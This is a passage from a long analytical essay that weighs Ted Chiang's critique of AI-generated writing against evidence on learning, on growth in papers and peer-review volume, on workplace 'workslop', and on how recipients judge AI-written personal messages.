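| Saw an AI-written example, did not practise | 2,003 | about 50% | 51% | 52% |

The advantage of practising with AI over practising alone was just as large a day later. Yet when the researchers described the first experiment to 150 other people, 65 per cent expected practising alone to teach more.

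The AI-practised letters scored higher in the comparison with professional editors, which is striking because the editors averaged 25 years of experience, but readers were equally willing to interview both groups. The higher scores may show only that these letters followed the five principles more closely, since the tool followed the same principles and GPT-4o checked for them.

People who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter learned as much as people who practised with the tool, and finished over two minutes sooner. This contradicts the premise that people improve only through effort. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learn from good examples, and that a model can supply one that fits what the learner is working on.

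But the practice lasted only about four minutes, which is too short to expect much benefit from effort, and people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. In the test, participants also edited somebody else's letter using rules they had just learned, whereas a student writing an essay has to find something to say and work out whether it is true, which is what Chiang means by learning to think. The experiments show that AI can teach people to edit in a particular style and that less effort doesn't always mean less learning, but they don't cover students who use a model for four years.

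In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. They asked more when the researchers made requests cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted results had overstated their ability. Weaker solvers may have asked more, since people chose whether to ask, though Wu and colleagues tried to account for initial ability in their model.

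The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. Readers can see what makes a finished cover letter good, but they can't see the reasoning behind the answer to a puzzle. Lira and colleagues suggest the same about maths and programming. An argumentative essay falls somewhere in between, since readers can see the order of its points but not the points its author rejected.

### What reviews of the evidence found

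The most careful survey of such studies is Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (10 November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. Their collection of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students.

Walker and colleagues separate using AI to produce work, such as drafting an essay, from using it to learn, such as asking for an explanation. Learning gains were more common when students used AI to learn, but neither use improved learning consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation sooner but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Several other studies found that students who had used AI to study still did better three days to a week later. The review found no evidence on whether gains last longer than that. *Is AI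 Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week report on the findings, notes that almost all of them came with caveats.

Few of the 52 papers concern writing. The most relevant is by Contractor and Reyes, who studied American college students. Those who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones with it, but the improvement disappeared when they later wrote an essay without it. This fits the weight-room argument, though losing the improvement is different from becoming worse than before. The students also chose how to use AI, and Walker and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

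In January 2026, Deming thought the evidence showed that unrestricted AI harms learning. He changed his mind after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised. By November he had counted 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. He still thinks it is bad to let AI think and write for you, and good to have it criticise your work once you have done your own thinking.

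Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which would make a count like this too favourable. Deming checked for this by looking at the 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. That is reassuring but rough, because even if only half of such studies came out positive, nine or more out of 14 would be positive about a fifth of the time. Summaries in this field also warrant caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled results on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

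Several of these writers advise people to write first and bring in AI afterwards. West Side Spirit's *Can AI Really Help You Become a Better Writer?* cites the participants in the brain study who first wrote alone, and whose brain activity rose when they switched to ChatGPT. This is weak support because of the problems with that session, and the article says researchers need to test the idea more.

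### Where the argument stops applying

Chiang accepts that some text simply needs to exist. A landlord's notice about the bins, for example, is useful whether or not writing it keeps the landlord mentally fit. However, whether a task counts as training depends on who does it. A routine letter to a client is a chore for a senior solicitor but part of a trainee's education. A firm that automates all such letters gets them faster, and may find in ten years that fewer of its people can write the difficult ones.

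Adults who already write well are no longer learning the skill, but they could lose it without practice. Lira and colleagues mention research in which drivers who relied on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory. Nobody has followed experienced writers for long enough to know whether writing skill declines in the same way. They also mention players of the board game Go, whose decisions became better and more original after programs surpassed them. Experts can evidently learn from a stronger machine, but Go players still have to play their own games, so they are more like a writer who studies a model's revisions than one who sends them off without studying them.

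Fourie expects researchers who write in a second language to gain the most from AI, because their difficulty with English has nothing to do with the quality of their evidence. He says studies of manuscripts fit this prediction, although they measure how much people publish, not how well they argue. For a Brazilian chemist who reasons perfectly well in Portuguese, AI takes over work that wasn't exercising her reasoning. A student writing in English to learn the language does need that practice. Fourie also sees a risk for the chemist, who may end up with "a better text and a weaker judge" if she delegates first putting the problem into words. He recommends that authors write their own account first, in any language, and then delegate the English.

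### Is generating text writing?

John Warner draws a much stricter line. In *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing* (2026), he argues that people who have ChatGPT write a first draft, or who brainstorm with it, are no longer writing. He grants that automated text has real uses, but doesn't count it as writing, which he defines as communicating with intention.

He had seen something like generated text long before 2022. Students trained in school on rubrics and five-paragraph essays handed in what he calls "writing-related simulations", padded with thesaurus words they didn't fully understand. They told him it was a good way to sound smart.

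This complicates the weight-room argument, because it suggests that many writing assignments were already poor exercise. A student who has ChatGPT do an assignment that rewards sounding smart misses little, because doing it by hand gives little practice. Powell sees more value in these assignments. He compares plain school prose to the scales a musician plays before improvising, and objects only when teachers make good writers keep practicing it. Nobody has compared the two kinds of assignment in an experiment on AI, so it isn't clear how much students lose by skipping either.

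We can't tell from Warner's definition of writing what happens to people's skills. Participants who looked at an AI-written cover letter weren't writing by any definition, but they wrote better afterwards. His objection is stronger for practised writers. Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI, has it check everything he writes and respond as different readers would. Warner answers that imagining a reader is one of a writer's central skills, and that Mollick would do better to keep practising it than to ask a program that doesn't read.

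Mollick, whom Warner quotes, is as tired of generated text as Warner is, and condemns using AI by default or without thinking. But he argues that it can help people who struggle with communication get their ideas across, and adds that "writing may not be thinking for everyone." Some results support him. In Doshi and Hauser's study, story ideas from GPT-4 helped the least creative writers most. In Lira and colleagues' experiments, weak writers gained about as much from practising with AI as strong ones. Meyer, a researcher quoted in West Side Spirit, worries that very weak writers and young children could be harmed by using these tools before they have basic skills. Lira and colleagues' participants were adults, about three-quarters of them with degrees, so their results don't show whether she is right.

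AI may change what people try to write. Suppose a man has put up with a broken boiler for two winters because he finds writing painful. With a chatbot, he turns three angry sentences into a clear letter to his landlord. By Chiang's measure, which counts the writer's choices, the letter contains very little of him. But he has still expressed some intention, where otherwise he would have written nothing. The experiments can't show how common such letters are, because every participant had to write something.

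## Does cheap text lead to more required text?

In his fifth premise, Chiang predicts that the more people use AI to produce the low-quality text that institutions require, the more of it institutions will require. He doesn't think paperwork would disappear if everyone refused to use AI.

In Chiang's example, one model expands a bulleted list into a document and another condenses it back into a list. The recipient ends up with the original list if both models work perfectly, and a worse one if they don't. The sender would have done better to send the list, and probably would have unless a rule, a boss or a convention demanded a document, so the example depends on an existing requirement. Chiang predicts that such requirements will grow, which is different from people sending more text than anyone asked for. Most of the evidence is about the text people send, because researchers can count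 that much more easily than what institutions demand.

### A ten-page report, before and after

Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a ten-page report and her manager takes half an hour to read it. With a model, she can write her notes, generate the report and check it in one hour. Her manager still needs half an hour to read it. The table shows how many minutes each of them spends. In the last column, the manager has a model condense each report into a list that he reads in three minutes.

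| | One report, no AI | One report, AI writes | Ten reports, AI writes | Ten reports, AI writes and condenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time | 600 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Manager's time | 30 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 630 | 90 | 900 | 630 |

If the company still wants one report, it saves nine hours. If the analyst keeps spending ten hours on reports, she produces ten, and the manager needs five hours to read them. With more than seven reports, the two spend more time in total than they did on one report without AI. The extra reports may be worth it, since the manager might learn about ten branches instead of one. If he uses a model to condense them and spends three minutes on each, ten reports take the same total time as one did without AI.

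The manager also has less reason to limit his requests. When a report took ten hours of his analyst's time, he had to consider what else she could be doing, and she had good reason to object. If each report takes one hour, she may not bother. In economics, an externality is a burden that a decision places on others and that the person deciding ignores. A manager creates one when he demands needless reports from his staff, as does an analyst who sends him reports he didn't request.

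However, a manager who reads everything he asks for will eventually stop asking, because each report takes him half an hour to read, however quickly it was written. *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading* (Shah, 2026) describes the same limit as a general problem, in which text has become almost free to produce but people's capacity to read it has not changed. Requirements can keep growing only where the person who sets them doesn't do the reading. Chiang's forecast is therefore more plausible for documents that an office collects and files than for documents that somebody needs to understand.

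### Papers on arXiv

Scientific papers provide some of the best public counts. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two. At the earlier growth rate of about 10 per cent a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026.

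AI-written prose can't account for all of the other 15,700 or so. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, and a fast-growing field would produce more papers even if people wrote all of them without AI. Researchers also use AI to write code and analyse data, so some of the extra papers report extra research. But Boboris writes that the number of submissions per author has risen sharply at open repositories in general, which an influx of new researchers wouldn't explain. Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media that arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

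On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. A single month can't show whether the cap slowed the growth. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit.

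The cap could help even if the total keeps rising. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

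Scientists choose to post on arXiv, though universities and funders that reward long publication lists give them a reason to. The figures show a large rise in the number of papers and more work for the people who check them, but they don't show that anyone requires more papers than before.

### Reviews of papers

Peer review is closer to Chiang's example, because each submitted paper requires other people to write reviews. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about 3.9 reviews per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. So the amount of required text can rise with the number of papers even if the conference doesn't change its rules.

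The number of submissions may have tripled since. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, wrote on social media that ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027. If that is right, the conference would need about 234,000 reviews to keep the same number per submission, and about 55,000 reviewers to keep the same workload.

Some reviewers already have AI write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the 2026 reviews and classed 15,899 as fully generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some use of AI. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but when he tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it classed none of them as fully generated. ICLR did not ban reviewers from using AI, but it required them to disclose it and held them responsible for what they submitted.

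The generated reviews gave higher scores than the human ones, though probably by less than the full point reported in the abstract of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. The averages in its results are 4.43 for generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3. The generated reviews also focused less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and were 84 per cent more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale.

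Emi argues that these reviewers delegated their judgement as well as their prose, because otherwise scores would be the same with and without AI. That is plausible, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be busier or less expert than the others, and might have given higher scores anyway. Comparing two reviews of the same paper doesn't rule that out.

Generated reviews can also create more work for the authors who receive them. They were longer on average, and Emi writes that they tend to ask for larger tests, more examples and extra experiments much like those already in the paper. One author reported a review with 40 generated questions. At ten minutes each, the answers would take almost seven hours, though the reviewer may have produced the questions in a minute. Here, text that was easy to generate created required writing for someone else. But this is one author's complaint,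 and nobody appears to have measured whether authors' replies have become longer since 2022.

Checking for misuse takes people's time too. ICLR found that many submissions cited documents that didn't exist. The software it used to flag suspicious references often flagged genuine ones, so at least three people examined each flagged paper.

### Documents at work

In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab used the word "workslop" in Harvard Business Review for AI-generated work that looks finished but has too little substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that they spent almost two hours dealing with each instance.

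If the manager in the earlier example received a report like that, he would spend 116 minutes on it instead of 30. Including the analyst's hour, the total would be 176 minutes, still far less than the original 630. So the company could save time even though the manager's work almost quadrupled. But not every piece of workslop replaces ten hours of writing, and a generated email that replaces one written in five minutes could easily take up more time than it saves.

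The survey is weak evidence on the size of the problem. Employees had to judge from the work itself whether a colleague had used AI, and people may be quick to blame AI for work that is merely bad. They also estimated their lost time from memory. Without a similar survey from before 2022, we can't tell how much time they used to lose to careless work by humans. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem, since employers might pay for coaching to fix it. The survey also covered only the work that colleagues sent, not whether employers had started asking for more of it.

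The engineer Colin Breck describes in more detail how this happens in *I Don't Want to Read What You Didn't Write* (2026). Colleagues who rarely wrote anything now use AI to produce long proposals, plans and meeting summaries. Design documents used to help a team agree on what to build, but some of his colleagues now build the thing first and then have AI describe it in exhausting detail. One replied to his comments on a proposal with an AI summary of them, which is almost exactly Chiang's example.

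Breck also explains why the sender may not notice the burden. The person who wrote the prompt already knows the background and can skim the output for the parts that matter, while the recipient lacks that background and has to consider every line. He mentions a survey in which 78 per cent of readers said they would stop reading an article if they thought AI had written it or helped to write it. People can't stop reading a design document as easily when their job depends on understanding it.

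His account is an anecdote, and companies seldom publish the internal documents that researchers would need to check how common his experience is. A company could examine its own documents. If its average design document had grown from five pages to fifteen since 2022 while the template stayed the same, that would be a rise in supply. Ten new compulsory headings in the template would be evidence of the rise in requirements that Chiang predicts.

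### If nobody reads it anyway

One reply to Chiang is that much of the text institutions require goes unread, so automating it harms nobody. He partly accepts this when he says that some text just needs to exist. In the earlier example, if the manager files the report unread, AI saves the analyst nine hours without harming any reader.

AI does save staff time, but that may make a pointless report harder to abolish. Staff who lose a day each month to a report have a reason to campaign against it, but if it takes only five minutes, they will probably just generate it. This is the best argument for Chiang's forecast, because a useless requirement could then survive and multiply without anybody wanting more text. Reliable figures on how much required text goes unread would help to test it, but there don't seem to be any.

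Writing a document can also be useful even if nobody reads it. A school that requires a teacher to write a risk assessment for a trip to the coast may never open the file, but she has to check the tide times to complete it. If a model fills in a plausible assessment, she may not check them, and the school may not find out until an investigator reads the file after an accident.

### Models as readers

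AI can also help with reading. A tenant who wants to know when she may leave a 60-page lease can save time by having a model find the clause, and she doesn't have to trust the answer because she can check it against the lease in a minute.

A judgement about a whole document is much harder to check. Emi cites the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, who points out that checking whether a generated review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. A manager who relies on a three-minute summary has the same difficulty, because he can't know what it left out unless he reads the report.

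Researchers disagree about how much of this help to allow. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes the machine learning conference's two sets of rules for reviewers. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because 398 people who were required to review in return for submitting had broken the rules they had agreed to.

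Summaries also make it easier to require more text, since a manager who never has to read a full report can ask for any number of them. Shah, whose title calls for "subtractive AI", complains that current incentives reward people for writing more and not for reading. A tool that showed the analyst that her report repeated last month's would save her and the manager time, while one that summarized it for him would encourage her to keep sending it.

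### Asking for less, or for something else

Several scientific institutions have also responded by changing what they accept. Before the monthly cap, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. It then required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

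ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language technology conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38 per cent of them from authors with no publication record it could find. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from October it will review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors will have to supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, and papers without one will enter a lottery for any places left over. ICLR has limited the number of papers per author for 2027 and will reject any excess at random.

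These rules limit what people may send rather than reducing what institutions require. They also add requirements other than text. A scientist now needs an endorser, a reviewer or a publication record, much as applicants on Freelancer.com came to depend on their work history once employers could learn little from a good letter. All of these are harder to generate than a paper, and newcomers have more trouble getting them.

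Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. She argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Her objection is strongest for a careful scientist who has three good papers in a month. But it leaves open who should check 40,000 submissions, and without a cap the careful scientist's papers would wait behind everyone else's.

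So far there is evidence of much more text and more work for the people who receive it, but not of institutions requiring more text, apart from small additions such as statements disclosing the use of AI. However, we would expect scientific institutions to resist longer requirements most strongly, because their moderators and reviewers are scarce and every extra paper adds to their work. Chiang's forecast applies more to offices that collect documents without reading them. A researcher could test it there by counting the pages that a city required from someone applying to build a house in 2019 and in 2026, and doing the same for grant applications and safety certificates.

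## Personal messages and sincerity

A child's fan letter doesn't need to be well written. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google ran an ad for its chatbot Gemini about a father whose young daughter admires the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot* quotes the father, who calls himself "pretty good with words" but says "this has to be just right". He asks Gemini to help his daughter write a letter telling McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is and that the girl plans to break her world record one day.

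*Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) reports that many viewers were disgusted that the father in the advertisement would use AI for something so personal. Google first replied that Gemini could provide a starting point or an early draft. A week after the advertisement first aired, the company dropped it from its Olympics rotation because of the feedback, but said it had tested well beforehand. The advertising research firm System1 had given it 4.4 out of 5.9, a good score compared with other Olympic advertisements. The complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they are weak evidence of what most viewers thought.

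Chiang argues that if the girl had written her letter to the athlete herself, it would probably have looked like countless others, but its value to both of them would come from its being heartfelt, not eloquent. He says the same about a sincere "I'm sorry". So a model that wrote more beautifully wouldn't solve the problem with a generated letter, which is that it isn't heartfelt.

### Who has to mean it

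Chiang denies that ChatGPT has communicative intention, the wish to convey something to someone through words. He compares ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete, which isn't trying to say anything to you or to the person you are texting.

But a person who accepts the suggestion "On my way" is telling her friend that she is on her way. Even if Chiang is right about the model, the message can still express the sender's intention. The father and daughter in the advertisement presumably wanted the athlete to know that they admired her.

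It is less clear how much of a generated message the sender means. Suppose a man misses his sister's birthday dinner, feels bad, and asks a model for an apology. The model writes that he has been thinking all week about the empty chair beside her. He is sorry, but he hasn't thought about the chair. If he sends the message unchanged, his sister may believe something false about him. A short apology he wrote himself would be less likely to mislead her because it would make fewer claims. He could also delete whatever isn't true and send an apology he means, though the model wrote the words.

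A model can express the regret the man already feels, but he may need to write the apology himself to find out what he should regret. If he had looked for his own words, he might have realised that his failure to phone hurt his sister more than his absence did. *The Machine Speaks*, a philosophical essay about chatbots, examines what happens to people's relationships and self-knowledge when machines speak for them.

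### Feeling, effort and concealment

People could object to a generated message because the sender doesn't feel what it expresses, made little effort, or hid how it was written. Greeting cards help to separate these objections. Few people mind a shop-bought card with a signature under the printed verse. Chiang points out that we don't copy the verse in our own handwriting, because that would feel dishonest. Copying takes more effort than signing, and the feeling may be the same, so the objection to copying must be that it hides who wrote the words.

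Passing off a model-drafted apology as one's own is like copying out a verse and claiming to have written it, even if the sender means what it says. If he says that a model helped, the apology is more like a greeting card that he has signed. However, the recipient of a card can see that someone else wrote the verse, while a generated apology looks like any other message unless the sender mentions the model.

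Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor, and her colleagues ran five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write emotional messages to loved ones, according to Briefly's *The Hidden Psychological Price of Letting AI Write 'I Love You'*. New York Tech's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) reports that people often felt guilty when they claimed the words as their own. *Using AI for Heartfelt Messages Triggers Self-Guilt* attributes the guilt to dishonesty and contrasts the messages with greeting cards, which don't deceive anyone.

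Concealing the use of AI matters much less when the model only translates what someone has written. A Polish nurse in Leeds, for example, might know what she wants to tell a colleague whose father has died but be unable to put it into English. If she writes the note in Polish and has a model translate it, the feeling, thought and effort are hers. Her colleague would have little reason to think less of the note if he found out.

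An experiment by Glikson and Asscher, described in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), supports this distinction. People found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive the sender, when he had written it with AI. The effect was smaller when he had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

### When the message says that AI helped

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found that admitting a model had helped doesn't solve the problem for warm messages, so concealment isn't the whole problem. They asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent a message thanking them, apologising, bragging or blaming them. GPT-4 wrote all the messages. Half the participants saw a line at the end saying that John had written parts of the message with the help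 of AI. Each participant rated how warm John seemed, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked people or apologised. The small rises in warmth when he bragged or blamed others were not statistically significant. If people simply disliked anyone who used AI, the label should have lowered all four ratings.

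Khadpe and colleagues argue instead that the label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender. In an earlier study, they asked 119 people to rate from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write what John wrote, and how likely a cold person would be. They scored each message by dividing the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 9 and 3 give 0.75, while equal ratings give 0.5, which means the message isn't evidence either way. John's apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blame message moved from 0.39 to 0.50, though that change could be due to chance.

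When Khadpe and colleagues asked participants why John had used AI, 73 of the 145 reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the other person.

In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, described by Dolan (2026) in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, 654 participants read a social media post, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. Those who learned that a chatbot had written the text gave lower ratings for the sender's mental effort and for how accurately the text reflected his feelings. Together these two ratings statistically accounted for the whole penalty for using AI. But participants made all their ratings after reading the same message, so a general dislike of the sender could have lowered every one.

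### Is it the machine or the ghostwriter?

People seem to object to a friend using AI to write a personal message much as they object to the friend having another person write it. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) showed 120 people a printed note that Anna received in hospital, with flowers, from her friend Roberta. Anna either had just had her first child or was terminally ill. Participants rated the note, learned who had written it, and rated it again. Its average authenticity rating was about 3.8 out of 5 at first. It rose to 4.35 when they learned that Roberta had written the note, but fell to 2.08 when they learned that she had used ChatGPT and to 2.15 when they learned that she had asked the florist to write it.

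Concealment probably caused only part of the fall, since the label on John's apology also lowered ratings. But Dorigoni and Giardino's participants first believed that the words were Roberta's, so they may have reacted like someone who finds out later. A better experiment would have the sender admit the help to one group of recipients and let another group discover it.

Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) summarises an earlier study of AI and effort in relationships. Participants in that study saw no significant difference between a partner who had help from AI and one who had help from a person, either in the partner's effort or in how appropriate the help was.

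Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, had 114 people each judge three of 25 things that friends do for one another. The more an activity required sincere effort, the less appropriate people thought it was for a friend to get help with it from AI or from strangers online. The link was weak for both kinds of help (a correlation of 0.22). People who objected to one kind of help generally objected to the other, a much stronger correlation of 0.81. Each activity had only 10 to 16 raters, too few to conclude much about birthday cards in particular.

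More recent research reached the same conclusion about which messages matter most. In six studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, psychologists at the University of Kent found that participants judged people most harshly for using AI to write love letters, apologies and wedding vows (Collins, *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*).

Outside these imagined scenarios, some people take a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had all used AI for advice on communicating with others. Most of them saw its use as a genuine attempt to develop or maintain a relationship. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. But the mother had asked for advice, as she might have asked a friend, and people who use AI themselves are probably more forgiving of it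 than others.

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI and romance, found that when people told their partners they had used AI, some partners were reassured that the sender had tried to get the message right, while others felt betrayed. One poster rejected the idea that the feelings could be the sender's if the words were not, writing that an apology that needs AI "isn't really coming from you".

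### When nobody mentions AI

In everyday life, recipients rarely know how a message was written. Zhu and Molnar's first experiment varied what participants knew about this. The 647 American participants imagined receiving an email from Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all the emails. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score with an average of 0.

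| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| It could be Alex's or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Participants who were told nothing about the source judged Alex as favourably as those who knew that he had written every word. Those reminded that he might have used a chatbot judged him only slightly less favourably. Zhu and Molnar treated the reminded group's rating as a mixture of the ratings from participants who knew he had used AI and those who knew he had not. This implies that the reminded group put the chance of AI authorship at about 19 per cent.

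Zhu and Molnar consider the guess of 19 per cent naive, since 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that is the share of people, not of messages. On average, participants had used AI this way on 2.25 of the 14 days, or about one day in six, and probably not for every message they sent on those days. Nineteen per cent may therefore be a reasonable guess, or even too high. The evidence of naivety is stronger for the group that learned nothing, which showed no sign of suspicion. When Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later, people were still unsuspicious, and heavy users of AI were no more likely than others to suspect its use.

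Neither kind of expectation had fallen much among these people. They predicted that a friend would write their own email, and they thought badly of a friend who didn't. The employers on Freelancer.com had learned to trust a good letter less. But they read many letters from strangers and could see who finished the job, whereas a person who receives a warm apology may never find out how the sender wrote it.

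The results also suggest that admitting AI use harms a sender's reputation more than hiding it. Molnar notes in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was AI-written* that people who hide it face almost no risk of detection. The experiment exaggerates the harm of admitting it for many users, because the Alex who did so hadn't changed a word of the AI's text. Someone who wrote half the message himself might be judged less harshly, though Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for messages written with AI assistance as well as for those written entirely by AI.

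*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* describes an experiment in which 219 pairs of people exchanged messages through an app, and the researchers randomly decided who could use suggested replies from Google. People disliked partners they suspected of using the suggestions, but actual use improved partners' impressions of each other. The suggestions were short, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a generated love letter.

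### Recommendation letters

In *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*, Ethan Mollick argues that a recommendation letter is valuable partly because the time a professor spends on it shows that she supports the student. He gave GPT-4 a job description and one line about an imaginary student who had earned an A in his course. Within seconds, it produced a letter that he thought was better than most he receives, although it had invented details about the student.

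Mollick worries that he may harm his students by writing their recommendation letters without AI. If a reader can't tell which letters took hours, the student with the more polished letter benefits, however little her professor thought about her. The signal of effort is lost much as it is in job applications, except that a professor who refuses to use AI harms someone else's chances. At the time, Mollick was still writing the letters himself.

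In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, researchers asked young people about supportive messages for patients at risk of suicide. Most disliked the idea of AI writing them, even if the care team reviewed and approved each one. One participant compared it to learning that a teacher had used AI for a school recommendation, which "hurt a little bit". It may have hurt because the letter had seemed to show what the teacher thought of the student, even though it might still have helped with admission.

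In *AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, the teacher Mr Honner describes finding a button for composing letters with AI in his school's college application portal. He wondered whether colleges that accept such letters could value what he has to say. He still writes his own because he thinks a good letter might make a difference, and he respects his students too much to give them less than his full effort.

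### Rituals

In *Large language models will upend human rituals* (2024), an article for The Economist, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and Henry Farrell, the political scientist who summarised Chiang's essay, call writing a reference letter a ritual. By rituals they mean the polite and procedural things people do because others expect them, which make it easier to work and live together. They open with Arthur C. Clarke's story in which monks buy a computer to write out the nine billion names of God, and the stars start to go out when it finishes.

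Like Chiang, they don't think a ritual needs originality. Many rituals consist of repeating clichés, and if an organisation only wants its members to affirm its values, a machine's words may work as well as a person's, or better. In Programmable Mutter's *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, Farrell describes a friend who spent hours on a thoughtful diversity statement and then had ChatGPT write one. The friend submitted their own but suspected that the organisation would have preferred ChatGPT's blander one.

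The argument is different for rituals in which one person judges another. Fourcade and Farrell's example is a bad performance review, which an employee may accept if she thinks her manager worked hard on it, but not if she suspects he left it to an algorithm. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman to argue that social life depends on people believing that others are sincere. If everyone suspects everyone else of using a model, that belief weakens, and the ritual becomes less connected to any real knowledge of the person being judged.

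The argument is not backed by measurements, and most of its examples come from organisations. It also applies to thank-you notes and condolences, where the recipient mainly wants to know that someone thought of them. But it depends on people becoming suspicious, and Zhu and Molnar found almost no suspicion in ordinary messages. Generated thank-you notes could therefore become more common for years while recipients continued to trust them.

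Farrell also points out that people mechanised ceremony long before computers, as with Tibetan prayer wheels. Greeting cards are a more familiar example. People accept them because everybody knows how they work, and the sender still has to choose one, sign it and remember the date. Generated messages could become an equally open convention if recipients come to assume that a model helped with the wording. They would then read an eloquent letter roughly as they read the verse in a card, and look elsewhere for signs that the sender cared. Molnar advises anyone who wants to sound heartfelt now to phone, leave a voicemail or say it in person.

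## Is the harm creative or social?

Chiang's complaint could describe two different harms, because it covers both personal writing, such as greeting cards, and literary writing, such as novels. Creative harm means that people's work gets worse or less varied. Social harm means that people lose something in their dealings with one another, such as trust, a shared range of voices and ideas, or clues to who is speaking. A greeting-card verse is usually a poor poem, but it does its job between friends. A novel written to the same standard would fail, even if its author were honest about where the sentences came from.

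Chiang treats the harm as both creative and social. His title and many of his examples concern art, but he notes that viewers hated the fan-letter advertisement even though it didn't threaten artistic creativity. He also calls art "an act of communication between you and your audience". On that view, generated novels are a social harm too, because nobody is telling the reader anything. But someone who reads novels mainly for the plot would see a dull thriller and an insincere apology as separate problems.

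### One harm without the other

| | Nothing lost between people | Something lost between people |
|---|---|---|
| Works as good and as varied as before | A tenant turns three angry sentences into a clear letter about his boiler | A flawless apology offends the woman who learns that a model wrote it |
| Works worse or less varied | Hobbyists enjoy writing stories that all have much the same plot | A magazine receives so many similar stories that it stops reading unknown writers |

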